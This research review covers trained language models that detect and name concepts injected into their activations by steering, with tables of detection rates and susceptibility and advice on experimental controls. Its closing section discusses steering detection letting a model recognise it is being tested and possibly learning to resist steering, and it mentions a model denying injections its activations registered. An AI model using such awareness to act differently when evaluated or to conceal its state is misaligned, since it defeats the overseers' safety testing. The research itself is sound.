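Models can learn to detect steering, even if they rarely do so by default. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to say whether a concept had been injected and to name it. Half of the training examples contained an injected concept. The others included random vectors, misleading prompts and trials with no injection. Rivera and Africa then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

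After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. No model gave a false alarm on trials without an injection. Results varied widely between models, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

The models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector rather than any disturbance. Training used vectors computed as differences in means, and Gemma 2 9B also detected vectors from a logistic-regression probe 91% of the time. It detected only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which pointed in quite different directions, and it detected no random vectors. This selectivity comes partly from the training, which taught the models to ignore random vectors.

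Being able to report the steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered the models towards particular wrong answers to 150 factual questions and measured how often the models gave those answers.

| Model | Detection after training | Steered answer before training | Steered answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
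| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Steering worked better on all five models after training. However, a nonsensical answer counts as a failure of steering in this test, and strong steering often made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and often gave the wrong answer it was steered toward. Some of the original models' apparent resistance to steering was therefore incoherence. The share of correct answers would be a better measure of whether training made the models more vulnerable to steering.

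The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K and from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU. A model that has lost factual knowledge may be easier to push towards a wrong fact, whether or not it can detect steering. Comparing it with a model given the same amount of training on an unrelated task would help separate the effect of lost knowledge from that of better detection. There is no sign in the table that better detection itself makes a model easier to steer, since Qwen 2.5 7B detected most injections and changed the least.

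Rivera and Africa suggest that the models report steering through a separate pathway that does not correct the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the later layers gradually turned the effects of different injected vectors towards one shared direction. Adding the predicted result of this process at the last layer made the model report detection about as often as normal steering did. Nothing in this process removes the original vector or cancels its effect on the answer.

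Thompson and colleagues looked for wider benefits and found few. They trained Gemma 3 27B to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy, using weaker vectors and adding them only while the model read the prompt. A second version, also trained to name the concept, did so correctly 84.6% of the time. The version trained only on detection named only 2.6% of the concepts, so detecting a concept and naming it seem to be largely separate skills.

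Neither version became significantly better at strengthening a concept in its activations when told to think about it. In small tests, neither did better than the original model at saying whether an injected concept was a living thing or at naming its opposite. When the researchers injected "champions" and asked for the opposite, the version trained to name concepts answered "champions". A model with a usable representation of its own state should be able to do more than repeat the injected word.

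Graziano's theory would predict a link between monitoring and control, because it holds that the brain models its attention in order to direct it. Thompson and colleagues suggest that researchers have been training these skills in the wrong order. They argue that in people, the need to control attention probably came first and introspection followed. They propose training a model to control its concepts and then testing whether detection improves.

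### If the model knows that it is being steered

Most experiments on self-representations assume that the model cannot detect steering. If adding a vector for low ability improves a model's maths, the model might have checked its work because the vector lowered its estimate of its ability. It might also have checked its work because it detected a disturbance, in which case a vector for almost any concept could have had the same effect.

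A norm-matched random control would not rule this out, because both Lindsey's models and the ones Rivera and Africa trained detected random vectors much less often than meaningful ones. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as bread, would be a better control if the model detects it as often as the ability vector. Detection alone could not then explain any remaining difference in accuracy.

Weak steering can also help test whether detection explains a change in accuracy. Even after training, Gemma 2 9B detected no injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. If a vector for ability changes accuracy at a strength well below the one at which detection begins, detection is less likely to explain the change.

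This is probably a minor problem for most of the experiments on self-representations so far, which used models of roughly the size that Rivera and Africa tested. Those models reported at most 8% of injections before training. However, the Qwen model in *Latent Introspection* denied injections while its activations carried a signal of them, so asking a model whether it noticed anything is not enough. Researchers would have to look for such a signal and check whether removing it changes the effect of steering on accuracy.

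If a steered model abandons a wrong answer, restarts, and then gets the problem right, a grader that reads only the final answer will record no effect. Researchers should score the first attempt as well as the last. This is harder with reasoning models, which often write "Wait" even without steering, so researchers should measure how much steering changes how often they write it.

Detection matters most in safety tests that use steering to make a model act as if nobody were testing it. A model that can tell it is being steered has good evidence that it is in a test, even if the vector pushes it toward the opposite conclusion. Rivera and Africa warn that such tests may therefore be reliable only for a limited time. Their models did not use detection to resist steering, but nobody had trained them to. They suggest that a model might learn to resist if it were trained to answer correctly despite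 an injected vector, but it is not yet known whether a model can learn this and still detect steering reliably.
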